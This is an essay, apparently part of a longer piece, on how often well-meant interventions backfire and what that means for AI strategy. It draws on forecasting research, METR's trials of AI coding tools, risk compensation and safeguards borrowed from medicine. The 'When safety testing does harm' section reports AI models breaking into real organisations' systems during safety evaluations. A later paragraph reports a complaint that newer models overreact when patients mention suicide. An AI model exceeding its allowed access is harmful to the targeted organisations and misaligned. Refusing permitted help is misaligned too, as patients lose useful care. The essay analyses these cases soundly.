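Past accuracy is a better guide to who will forecast well. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people who forecast one study well tended to forecast others well, and they identified a group of "superforecasters". A panel of motivated forecasters who answered many surveys was also more accurate than average, but people who voluntarily came back repeatedly were not. To find good forecasters, researchers need questions whose answers will be known soon enough to score the forecasts.

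### The 80,000 Hours test

The careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the website Clearer Thinking (2015) tested whether people could tell if a social programme works, which is a simpler task than forecasting an experiment. They chose the ten programmes reviewed by the Campbell Collaboration that were easiest to explain and had the clearest results, including Scared Straight. According to WestEd, a research organisation that had worked on two of the reviews, more than 100 people read a short description of each programme and said whether it had a positive effect, no effect or a negative effect.

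The philosopher William MacAskill helped create a test that asks people to guess which of ten government programmes worked. The average score was 4 out of 10. In *Can you guess which government programs will work?*, MacAskill concludes that people are "barely any better than monkeys" at this. Random guessing among three answers would score 3.3 on average, so the description is fair for these ten programmes.

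The test may not be fair for social programmes in general. If most people share the same intuitions, their average score depends heavily on which ten programmes the test includes, however many people take it. Someone who could judge half of all programmes correctly would score 4 or less on a random set of ten about 38% of the time. These ten were also not chosen at random, and a selection that includes Scared Straight may contain more surprises than usual.

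The test takers were volunteers with a paragraph of information, so the result doesn't show how well professionals would do. It is better evidence about voters and donors, who often have little more information than that. People who knew Scared Straight only from the television film had little chance of noticing that it did harm.

### AI models as forecasters

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) later tested whether language models could forecast the results of experiments. The models received the plans that economists had published before running their studies, but not the results. They had no internet access, and the results came out after each model's knowledge cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

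The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. The table compares its errors, in standard deviations, with two simple benchmarks.

| Method | Median error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 |
| Average effect in the other papers in the sample | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Earlier studies of the same aid programme and outcome | 0.093 | 0.170 |

The last row comes from Vivalt's older data on development aid, where the effects were larger and therefore harder to predict closely. When Vivalt rescaled those effects to the size of the new ones, Astra still had smaller errors, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

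Astra's forecasts were also less exaggerated than people's usually are. When it predicted an effect 0.10 higher, the actual effect was about 0.086 higher on average. Vivalt also asked each model for a range with an 80% chance of containing the result. For five of the six models, the range contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. The models made larger errors where they gave wider ranges. On this evidence, the width of a model's range indicated when its forecast was likely to be wrong, whereas the people on the platform could not tell when theirs were.

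These results may overstate how well the models forecast. Vivalt started with 14,103 possible questions and could match only about a tenth of them closely enough to a reported result. Studies with detailed public plans may be easier to forecast than others. A model could also have learned a result from a seminar abstract or news story that appeared before the paper. Vivalt excluded papers with known early disclosures, and the models still beat the benchmarks when she left out the papers they had forecast most accurately.

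These results do not show that AI models can recognise a harmful programme, because the sample contains few negative results and the models made few negative forecasts. Astra's median error of 0.053 is also nearly as large as the average gain of 0.06 in the large education trials described earlier, so a forecast can be close to the true effect and still have the wrong sign.

### METR's trial of AI programming tools

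The clearest case in AI of forecasters predicting the wrong direction of an effect comes from a trial of AI programming tools. The research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) tested whether the tools make programmers faster, partly because faster programming could speed up AI research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The projects were open-source, meaning anyone can read the code and propose changes to it, and averaged about a million lines of code.

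Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw with even odds then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic models that were among the best available in early 2025. METR paid them $150 an hour.

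Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result. The experts received detailed information about the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI, and could earn up to $50 for an accurate prediction.

| Estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI | A 100-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
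| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 119 minutes |

On average, all three groups predicted the wrong sign, and the outside experts' forecasts were further from the result than the developers'. The forecasts had some basis, since Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very simple web server. The forecasters seem to have generalised from easy tasks to difficult ones, much as an aid agency might copy a programme that worked in one place to another where it doesn't.

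The developers' belief afterwards is more surprising, since they had just done the work and timed it themselves. But each developer did each task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Similarly, the cardiologists who prescribed the drugs in CAST and the men who remembered their Cambridge-Somerville counsellors fondly could not see what would have happened without the treatment.

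The trial gives much stronger evidence that the forecasts were too optimistic than that the tools slowed people down. METR's later account gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% more time, which excludes all the forecasts by a wide margin but only just excludes zero. In Cochrane's clinical trials, about 5% of results with a similar p-value have the wrong sign, and the chance of a wrong sign could be higher here because there were reasons to expect a benefit.

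The wrong predictions by the economists, machine learning experts and developers also count as one sign error, because all three groups were answering the same question and had probably read some of the same research. We can't tell from a single trial how often such experts get the sign wrong.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and no clear answer on the other nine. Several features of the trial would have made it hard for AI to help, such as the developers' deep knowledge of their own code and the projects' high standards. The researchers warned that the result did not show that AI tools are useless elsewhere, or that future models would fail to help in the same setting.

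### How quickly the finding expired

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and took the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

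Both estimates suggest a benefit, but neither rules out a slowdown. METR also considers them unreliable, because the people and tasks in the experiment were no longer typical. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI.

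One participant told METR they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight others that take 2 hours either way. The ten tasks take 56 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the other eight, the experiment will show no saving.

Selection of this kind hides the benefits of AI, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably made developers faster by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

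If METR is right, the sign of the effect changed within about a year. In July 2025, Becker and colleagues reported the slowdown, which they had measured with tools from February to June. A software company that banned AI tools because of the paper would have been following good evidence, but by February 2026 the ban would probably have been slowing its developers down. Medical findings can also become outdated, as the research on beta-blockers suggests, but doctors had decades to use that original result.

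The forecasters' predictions had the wrong sign for the AI tools of early 2025 and probably the right sign for those of early 2026. They may have been right about the general direction of AI but wrong about how soon it would help skilled people with difficult work. Their predictions would still have been bad advice for anyone deciding in early 2025 whether to use the tools.

The second experiment also shows why beliefs about AI may get harder to test. As people became convinced that the tools help, fewer of them would agree to random assignment. The same thing happens in medicine when doctors are too sure of a treatment to randomize their patients. METR is considering shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks that everyone has to complete, but the tools will have changed again by the time it has a reliable answer.

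### Forecasts about AI strategy

METR could measure how long developers took, but judgments about AI strategy, such as whether a policy or research programme makes a catastrophe less likely, usually can't be checked against an outcome for years, and perhaps never clearly. The evidence is mostly thoughtful people's probability estimates.

The most explicit odds are still the two from Karnofsky's October 2025 interview: Wiblin's 60/40 for work with a smaller scope, judged within a few decades, and Karnofsky's "worse than 51/49" for effects on the very long-run future. If every effort does either one unit of good or one unit of harm, 100 efforts at 60/40 produce 60 units of good and 40 of harm, a net gain of 20. At 51/49 the net gain is 2, so it would take 1,000 efforts to achieve the same result. Someone who believed Karnofsky's odds would have good reason to prefer work with a smaller scope,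 even if each success mattered much less.

Nobody could check such odds against experience any time soon. We would need the results of about 100 separate efforts to distinguish 60/40 from even odds with reasonable confidence, and nearly 10,000 to distinguish 51/49. Both estimates are therefore expressions of doubt rather than measurements. The forecasting studies give us no reason to trust them less for being modest. But the studies also found that past accuracy is a good guide to whom to believe, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts about the long-run effects of AI strategy.

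The collection *Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety* (2026) and the other writers mentioned at the start describe specific ways safety work could do harm. Several of these resemble mechanisms from cases where researchers could measure the outcome.

| Action | How it could backfire | A similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Research on alignment | Developers see signs of progress and become too confident that a system is safe | In CAST, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats while more patients died |
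| Refusing to work at AI companies | Less cautious people take the jobs | In Bangladesh, families gave up wells with arsenic and some switched to dirtier water |
| Keeping the number of leading companies small | Regulation becomes easier, but a few companies gain too much power | Combined hormone therapy prevented hip fractures and caused strokes |
| Solving the safety problems that executives can see | Companies release systems sooner, with the hidden problems still unsolved | In FEAST, boluses resolved the visible signs of shock more often, but more children died |

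The comparisons show that something like these mechanisms has happened elsewhere, but not how often they operate in AI. The length of the list is a poor guide to the odds of harm, because anyone could write an equally long list of ways in which the same actions might help. The list may also include harmless actions and omit harmful ones. Before the trials, for example, few people could have named a convincing way for a prison visit to cause crime.

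Such a list is more useful for deciding what to watch. If alignment research might make companies overconfident, we can check whether they release systems sooner after a research success. That would test one step of the argument within a year or two instead of several decades, though it wouldn't settle whether the research helps overall.

### When safety testing does harm

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into the systems of real organisations during safety evaluations. These evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, and their purpose is to prevent that kind of damage. The disclosures show that a safety measure can cause direct harm, as well as waste time and money.

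The break-ins have to be weighed against the accidents that testing prevented, which nobody can see because they didn't happen. The break-ins alone therefore don't show that testing does more harm than good.

Suppose a year of testing causes two break-ins that each do one unit of damage, but also leads developers to fix faults that might otherwise have caused an accident doing 100 units of damage. If the chance of that accident was 1 in 20, the tests prevented five units of damage on average and were worth running. If it was 1 in 200, they prevented half a unit on average and did more harm than good. In both cases, the public record would show two break-ins and no accident.

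Developers may also learn something they needed to know from the break-ins. A model that attacks a real organisation during a test might have done the same later for a customer, with nobody watching. This knowledge partly offsets the damage if the developer uses it to make the model safer, but much less so if the developer only repairs the test and releases the model anyway.

It can also be that only one version of an intervention is harmful, as the two steroid trials showed. Testing a model in an environment with no route to the outside world might likewise keep most of the benefit without the break-ins. The incidents are strong evidence against testing with weak isolation, but to judge testing as a whole we would also need to know how developers would have behaved without it.

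## What the rates imply for AI strategy judgments

Researchers have measured rates from 2% to 40% in medicine, social policy and development aid. These rates don't measure how often AI strategy judgments point in the wrong direction, but they can inform a starting guess. If a judgment has a 70% chance of being right, and acting on it would do as much harm if wrong as good if right, the action's expected value is 40% of what it would be if the judgment were certain. If the harm would be twice the benefit, the figure is only 10%.

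### Why an average would mislead

| Rate | What it counts | Kind of error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | Trials of established medical practices that found them no better than a lesser standard | Harm and no benefit together | Herrera-Perez and colleagues |
| 40% | Articles on established medical practices with the same result | Harm and no benefit together | *A decade of reversal* |
| 10% | Observational claims for which a trial found a significant effect in the opposite direction | Harm only | Young and Karr |
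| 4% | Crime prevention studies that found significant harm | Harm only | Welsh and Rocque |
| 39% | Wrong predictions of the sign of an aid programme's effect in a new setting | Wrong prediction | Vivalt |
| 21% | Clinical trial estimates with the wrong sign | Chance error | van Zwet and colleagues |
| 2% | Statistically significant trial estimates with the wrong sign | Chance error | van Zwet and colleagues |

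These seven figures average 20%, but that average is not a meaningful rate because they measure different things. The 24% and 40% combine harmful practices with useless ones, while the 10% and 4% leave out the useless ones. The 39% includes many wrong predictions about programmes that hardly affect anyone. The 21% and 2% would not change even if experts had been right about every treatment.

Weighting each figure by its number of cases would make the average worse. The 23,551 clinical trials outnumber all the other cases several times over, so the result would mostly reflect chance errors in trials rather than mistakes by experts. Some cases would also count twice, such as the hormone therapy trials, which contributed to both the 10% and the 24%.

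Reversal rates also vary between fields. Haslam and colleagues used much the same method that produced the 24% and found a reversal rate of 13% in cancer journals. If the rate can nearly halve between general medicine and cancer medicine, there is little reason to expect medicine's rate to hold for AI strategy.

The rates of harm are the most relevant to AI strategy judgments. They are the 4% and 10% in the table, 5% for evaluations of aid programmes and, on a rough estimate, 5% to 14% for tested medical practices. These rates count only harm that a study detected. Nobody can run such a study on most AI strategy judgments, so their rate of detected harm would be close to zero even if half of them did harm.

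Alternative medicine has the same problem. Science-Based Medicine argues that alternative treatments "never go away", because practitioners don't drop them when the evidence goes against them. An audit of the remedies homeopaths have abandoned would find very few, but that wouldn't show whether the rest work.

### Why AI strategy might do worse

Doctors make mistakes even though they have a lot of evidence. Science-Based Medicine estimates that about 80% of medical interventions are supported by compelling evidence, and that 30% to 60% are supported by randomized trials, depending on the specialty. People who work on AI strategy can't test a treaty in a randomized trial.

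They may also never find out that they were wrong. *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), a post co-written by Luc Brinkman of Lens Academy, calls this "hidden failure". A company with a bad product loses customers, but an AI safety project can have users, citations and funding and still achieve nothing or make things worse. According to the post, doubts of this kind led Jesse Clifton to step down in 2025 as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation.

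The post breaks impact into two parts:

impact = adoption × effectiveness

Adoption is easy to measure, but effectiveness usually isn't. If the work does harm, wider adoption means more harm. Suppose a training course leads each participant to do work that makes things worse by one unit. The course does 10 units of harm with 10 participants and 1,000 units with 1,000, but the organisers see only that it is popular.

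Feedback also lets people improve a practice that starts badly. Around 1990, surgeons took up keyhole removal of the gallbladder without good evidence that it was safe, and they damaged the bile duct much more often than in open surgery. Science-Based Medicine reports that these injuries became less common as surgeons gained practice, although compelling evidence that the new method was better took years to arrive. A surgeon usually learns about a damaged duct within weeks, but someone who advises a government on AI may never learn whether the advice helped.

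Another difference is that companies and governments can anticipate a policy and plan around it. *notes on risk compensation* examines how AI developers might respond to safety work by doing more capabilities work, much as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. Suppose each capability advance adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and a company will accept a total risk of 10%, so it makes five advances. If safety research then halves the risk of each advance, the company makes ten, and the total risk is still 10%.

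If the company underestimates all the risks by half, it takes ten steps before the research and twenty after it, and the true risk is 20% both times. This fits the conclusion in *notes on risk compensation* that not much changes if people disagree proportionally about the size of the risk. A disagreement about how well safety work reduces risk is more serious. If the company judged the original risk correctly but believes the research cut it by three-quarters when it really cut it by half, it will take twenty steps, and the true risk will rise from 10% to 20% even though the research made each step safer.

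These examples assume that the company uses up the whole safety gain. If it took only seven steps after the research, the risk would fall from 10% to 7%. Nobody has reliably measured whether real developers typically take enough extra risk to cancel the benefit of safety research.

Side effects can come from the research itself as well as from other people's reactions to it. In *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session, someone asked the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the long-term future and to explain why. He found it most plausible that he had crowded out people who would have done better work. He also thought he might persuade others of a mistake. If he is 80% sure of a view and convinces people of it, there is a 20% chance that he has pushed them in the wrong direction, and over many issues this is bound to happen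 sometimes.

### Why it might do better

An AI strategist who assumes a 40% failure rate may be too pessimistic, because the medical audits probably overrepresent doubtful practices. In development aid, doubtful programs seem to be underrepresented instead.

Most of the failed interventions in the crime prevention reviews had no detectable effect. In the estimate that Harris and Buchbinder cite for medical care, ineffective care is also far more common than harmful care.

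Christiano made a similar argument about efforts to do good, including his own research. He thinks that once people are seriously trying to help, the chance that their work doesn't matter is usually much more important than the chance that it does harm. In his view, people who worry about large accidental harms often make a huge quantitative error, because changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort, and few people do it by accident.

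Daniel Filan, another participant, agreed that wasted effort was the bigger concern but thought AI was a reason for extra care. The people who first tried to build AI were doing the sort of thing someone trying to help the world would do, and their work had a serious chance of turning out very badly. Efforts to make AI safe belong to the same field and may carry similar dangers.

Christiano replied that even if he tried full-time to speed up AI, he would be a small part of that effort, whereas he is a much larger part of the work that would suffer if AI arrived sooner. If 10,000 people are advancing AI and 100 are working on alignment, one more alignment researcher adds 1% to alignment work. Even if that researcher accidentally sped up AI as much as a full-time developer does, this would add only 0.01% to the work on AI. For the harm to cancel out the benefit, a 1% speed-up would have to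 do 100 times as much harm as 1% more alignment work does good.

Another participant pointed out a weakness in this argument. If people who worry about AI risk are right about where the technology is heading and most of the field is wrong, their ideas could speed it up far more than an average developer's. If one alignment researcher had the effect of 50 developers, the accidental contribution would be 0.5%, and the ratio would fall from 100 to 2.

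Christiano's argument is strongest for research that isn't directed against anyone. He thought the numbers would be different for attempts to gain political power or undermine other people's plans. Many AI strategy judgments involve such attempts, including whether to restrict exports to a rival country or limit the number of leading companies. For these judgments, the argument that large accidental harms are unlikely is much weaker.

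A related argument is that deliberate effort should at least beat no effort, because people who study a problem in advance usually handle it better than people who improvise, even if neither group can practise first. The crime prevention studies support this, since significant benefits outnumbered significant harms by more than ten to one. But planning mainly improves the effects planners have in mind, and Cabot's carefully planned mentoring programme still failed to prevent crime. AI strategists are also more often changing what other people, with plans of their own, would have done, and are rarely choosing between planning and doing nothing.

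Some AI judgments are narrow enough to check, as METR showed with its trial of programming tools. A reader who uses language models in health care complained, in a comment on the post about hidden failure, that newer models overreact when a patient mentions suicide, so the reader's application still runs on older ones. If the complaint is right, a safety measure is keeping better models away from patients. One comment is weak evidence, but a developer could test this by giving old and new models a few hundred sample conversations and having doctors rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

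A test like that could show whether a safety measure makes a model less helpful, but not whether it lowers the risk of a catastrophe. The case for optimism is therefore strongest for judgments that people can test soon, and the case for pessimism for broad judgments about policy, competition and the long-run future. A single base rate of sign reversal would be too high for the first group and too low for the second.

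### When side effects outweigh the direct effect

A simple model shows how large the side effects must be before good intentions become little better than a coin toss. Suppose an action has a direct benefit d, such as making an AI system more reliable. It also has many side effects, such as changes in how fast companies work and which advisers governments trust. Assume that the side effects together follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. Then

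total effect = d + side effects

and the chance that the total is positive is Φ(d/s), with Φ as in the formula for aid programmes.

| Standard deviation of the side effects (s) | d/s | Chance that the action does more good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the direct benefit | 2 | 98% |
| Equal to the direct benefit | 1 | 84% |
| 4 times the direct benefit | 0.25 | 60% |
| 40 times the direct benefit | 0.025 | 51% |

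In this model, Wiblin's 60/40 odds for smaller-scope work imply side effects about four times as large as the direct benefit. Karnofsky's "worse than 51/49" for the very long run implies side effects more than 40 times as large. Christiano guessed that, because of ripple effects like these, about half of well-intentioned actions probably make the world worse in hindsight. This is compatible with his relaxed view of accidental harm, because unpredictable effects give no reason to expect harm in advance.

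An action with poor odds can still be worth taking. Side effects with a mean of zero don't change the expected total, so the action is worth d on average however large s is. If d is 1 and s is 40, the action has a 51% chance of a gain that averages about 32 and a 49% chance of a loss that averages slightly less, so the expected gain is 1.

But side effects that are slightly negative on average can cancel that gain. If their mean is −1 instead of zero, the expected total is zero, and if it is −2, the action does harm on average. The chance of a net benefit falls only from 51% to 50% and then to 49%, a change too small to notice. Opponents who work to undo an action would push the mean below zero, and allies who build on the action would raise the mean above zero.

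Estimating the mean result with a standard error as small as the direct benefit would require measuring 1,600 similar actions if the standard deviation of the results is 40 times the direct benefit, but only 16 if it is 4 times. This is a good argument for preferring actions with a smaller scope. Their expected benefit may be lower, but people have some hope of finding out whether it is real.

Funders who support many projects can also hope that some of the side effects cancel out. If 100 projects have independent side effects, their direct benefits add up to 100d, while the standard deviation of their total side effect is only 10s. A 60% chance that one project does more good than harm becomes a chance of over 99% for the whole set, and a 51% chance becomes 60%. But AI safety projects may share their side effects. If they all draw talent and money into AI, for example, the side effects will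 add up instead of cancelling, and funding 100 projects will be about as risky as funding one.

### Updating from a base rate

A base rate is only a starting point, and evidence about a particular judgment should move the estimate. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often the evidence would appear if the judgment were right than if it were wrong.

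Suppose that 70% of confident AI strategy judgments have the right sign. Nobody has measured the true share, but 70% lies between the 61% of sign predictions that were correct for a median aid programme and outcome and the 91% of significant crime prevention effects that were helpful. The odds that a judgment is right are then 7 to 3. Supporting evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 21 to 3, which is an 87.5% chance that the judgment is right.

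| Base rate | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 91% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 82% | 94% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 87.5% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 93% | 96% | 99% |

Anyone who claims a ratio of 3 for a theoretical argument about AI is claiming that it points in the right direction about as reliably as a typical randomized trial. In the figures from van Zwet and colleagues, a clinical trial's non-significant estimate has the right sign 71% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 2.4 if we start from even odds. The ratio is about 3.8 for all estimates together and about 49 for significant ones. By the same calculation, earlier studies of an aid programme in other places would give a ratio of about 1.6.

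The usual reasons for confidence often deserve a likelihood ratio close to 1. Expert support is one of them, because the 70% already refers to judgments that experts trust, and raising the estimate for that support would count it twice. Only evidence that sets a judgment apart from others in its class should raise the estimate. Praise from participants doesn't do this if a harmful programme would have received it too, as Scared Straight did.

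Agreement among advisers can also mislead. If three advisers had each worked out independently that a policy would help, and each opinion had a ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 27 and the chance of being right would rise from 70% to 98%. If all three had instead been convinced by the same essay, the chance would rise only to 87.5%, the same as with one adviser.

A prediction that could fail is better evidence. Suppose a think tank recommends a law requiring AI companies to report accidents, and claims that the companies will disclose problems sooner as a result. Suppose also that the chance of seeing faster disclosure within a year is 60% if the claim is right and 20% if it is wrong. Faster disclosure would have a ratio of 3 and raise the estimate from 70% to 87.5%. No change in disclosure would have a ratio of 0.5 and lower the estimate from 70% to 54%.

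A successful prediction would confirm only one of the two steps in the think tank's argument. The think tank also has to be right that earlier disclosure lowers the risk of a catastrophe. If each step has an 87.5% chance of being true and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 77%.

A good forecasting record could justify the same ratio. If someone has correctly answered three-quarters of similar yes-or-no questions, where both answers had looked equally likely, their answer to the next one deserves a ratio of 3. But nobody has such a record for the long-run effects of AI strategy.

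### How sure to be before acting

The chance of being right matters less than what happens if the judgment is wrong. Suppose an action produces a benefit b if the judgment is right and a harm h if it is wrong, and the chance that it is right is p. The expected value is

pb − (1 − p)h

which is positive only if p is greater than h/(b + h). If the harm would equal the benefit, the threshold is 50%. It is 67% if the harm would be twice the benefit, and 90% if it would be nine times the benefit.

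The next table gives the action's expected value as a share of b, the value it would have for someone certain of the judgment.

| Chance of being right | Harm equal to the benefit | Harm twice the benefit | Largest harm worth risking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | −47% | 1.04 times the benefit |
| 60% | 20% | −20% | 1.5 times |
| 70% | 40% | 10% | 2.3 times |
| 87.5% | 75% | 63% | 7 times |

If an action has a 70% chance of helping, someone who ignores the chance of harm overvalues it by a factor of 2.5 when the harm would equal the benefit, and by a factor of 10 when the harm would be twice the benefit. In the second case, raising the chance of helping to 87.5% makes the action look about six times as good. People with a favourite plan therefore have a strong incentive to overstate the likelihood ratio of their evidence.

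This calculation leaves out actions that do nothing. We can include them by treating the non-significant effects in the crime prevention reviews as zero and assuming that benefits and harms were equally large. An average programme is then worth about a third of one that is certain to help. About nine-tenths of the shortfall comes from programmes with no clear effect and a tenth from harmful ones. The average programme would do harm only if the harms were more than ten times as large as the benefits. For ordinary social programmes, Christiano is right that wasted effort is the bigger problem. In AI, the worst harms might be more than ten times as large as a typical benefit, but so might the largest benefits.

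The threshold also applies to caution. A decision to delay a law, turn down a grant or keep research secret rests on a judgment about what improves the outcome, and that judgment can have the wrong sign too. People who cite the record of reversals only against other people's proposals are using it selectively.

When the odds are poor, finding out more can be worth more than acting. Suppose a test could show whether a judgment is right before anyone acts on it. If the judgment has a 70% chance of being right, there would be a 70% chance of going ahead and gaining b, and otherwise no loss. The test would raise the expected value from 0.4b to 0.7b if the harm from being wrong would equal the benefit, and from 0.1b to 0.7b if the harm would be twice the benefit. Real tests are imperfect and waiting for one has drawbacks, so these gains of 0.3b and 0.6b are upper limits on what a test is worth.

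### Safeguards that AI strategy could borrow from medicine

Drug companies normally test a new drug in stages. They give it to a few dozen people to look for dangerous effects, then to a few hundred to see whether it seems to work, and then to hundreds or thousands in a randomized trial. Each stage limits how many people a bad drug can hurt. Herrera-Perez and colleagues recommend testing treatments before they become widespread, because doctors are reluctant to give up a practice once they have adopted it. But according to Science-Based Medicine, cancer doctors stopped using bone marrow transplants for breast cancer almost immediately after a negative study in 2003.

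AI strategists could copy this for training programmes, advice to companies and some regulations. According to Brinkman's post, for example, AI safety fellowships have no trouble finding participants. A fellowship with too many good applicants could choose among the borderline ones by lottery, as Tennessee's preschools did, and compare what those admitted and those turned away are doing three years later. If the fellowship raised the share working on AI safety from 40% to 60%, a study with about 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The organisers would then know whether the fellowship had changed what people work on, but not whether the extra work lowered the risk from AI.

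Small trials are less useful when the harm appears only at full scale. A government can test a reporting rule on a few companies, but it has no small-scale way to test what would happen if three companies controlled the most powerful AI systems. A programme can also work in small trials and fail when it is expanded, as No Lean Season did.

Medical researchers also decide in advance what results would make them stop a trial, and an independent committee usually checks the results along the way. This is how trials like the one of estrogen with progestin can end early. Because it checks repeatedly, the committee needs stricter limits than an ordinary significance test. If it checked five times and stopped whenever p fell below 0.05, it would have about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of a treatment with no effect.

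A funder could write a similar rule before supporting an AI project. For example, a funder worried that alignment research will make companies overconfident might plan to reconsider the grant if two companies cite the research as a reason to release a model sooner. Someone who doesn't depend on the project should decide whether that has happened. The rule would be cruder than a medical one, because nobody knows how many such citations would appear if the research were doing good overall. But the funder would still find it harder to explain away bad news.

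Regulators can also approve a treatment provisionally. In 2008 the FDA granted accelerated approval to bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer that had spread. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that the drug cost $88,000 per patient per year and that later research found no improvement in overall survival. The FDA withdrew the approval for that use in November 2011. A law on AI could likewise expire after three years unless legislators renew it. But the FDA had survival data to go on, and an expiry date achieves little if legislators have learned nothing more by then.

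Tracking harms is probably the easiest safeguard to copy. Before a project begins, its staff could list the ways it might backfire and what evidence would show each one, then ask a critic to add to the list. Someone other than the staff should later check for that evidence. Of the 396 medical reversals, 64% came from studies with no industry funding and only 9% from studies funded only by industry, although industry funded 35% to 49% of registered trials over much of the same period. Companies may prefer to test new products rather than established practices, but they also have little reason to pay for a study that could end sales of an old product. Organisations that promote an AI policy have a similar conflict of interest when they evaluate it.

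These safeguards are most valuable for actions that people can undo. Suppose an action has a 70% chance of being right and would do twice as much harm if wrong as good if right. If its supporters would notice the problem in time to prevent half the harm, its expected value rises from 10% to 40% of the naive figure, the same as if the possible harm had only equaled the possible good. Legislators can repeal a reporting law and a funder can end a fellowship, but nobody can withdraw a published technique that makes AI systems more capable, so a researcher should be more confident before publishing one.
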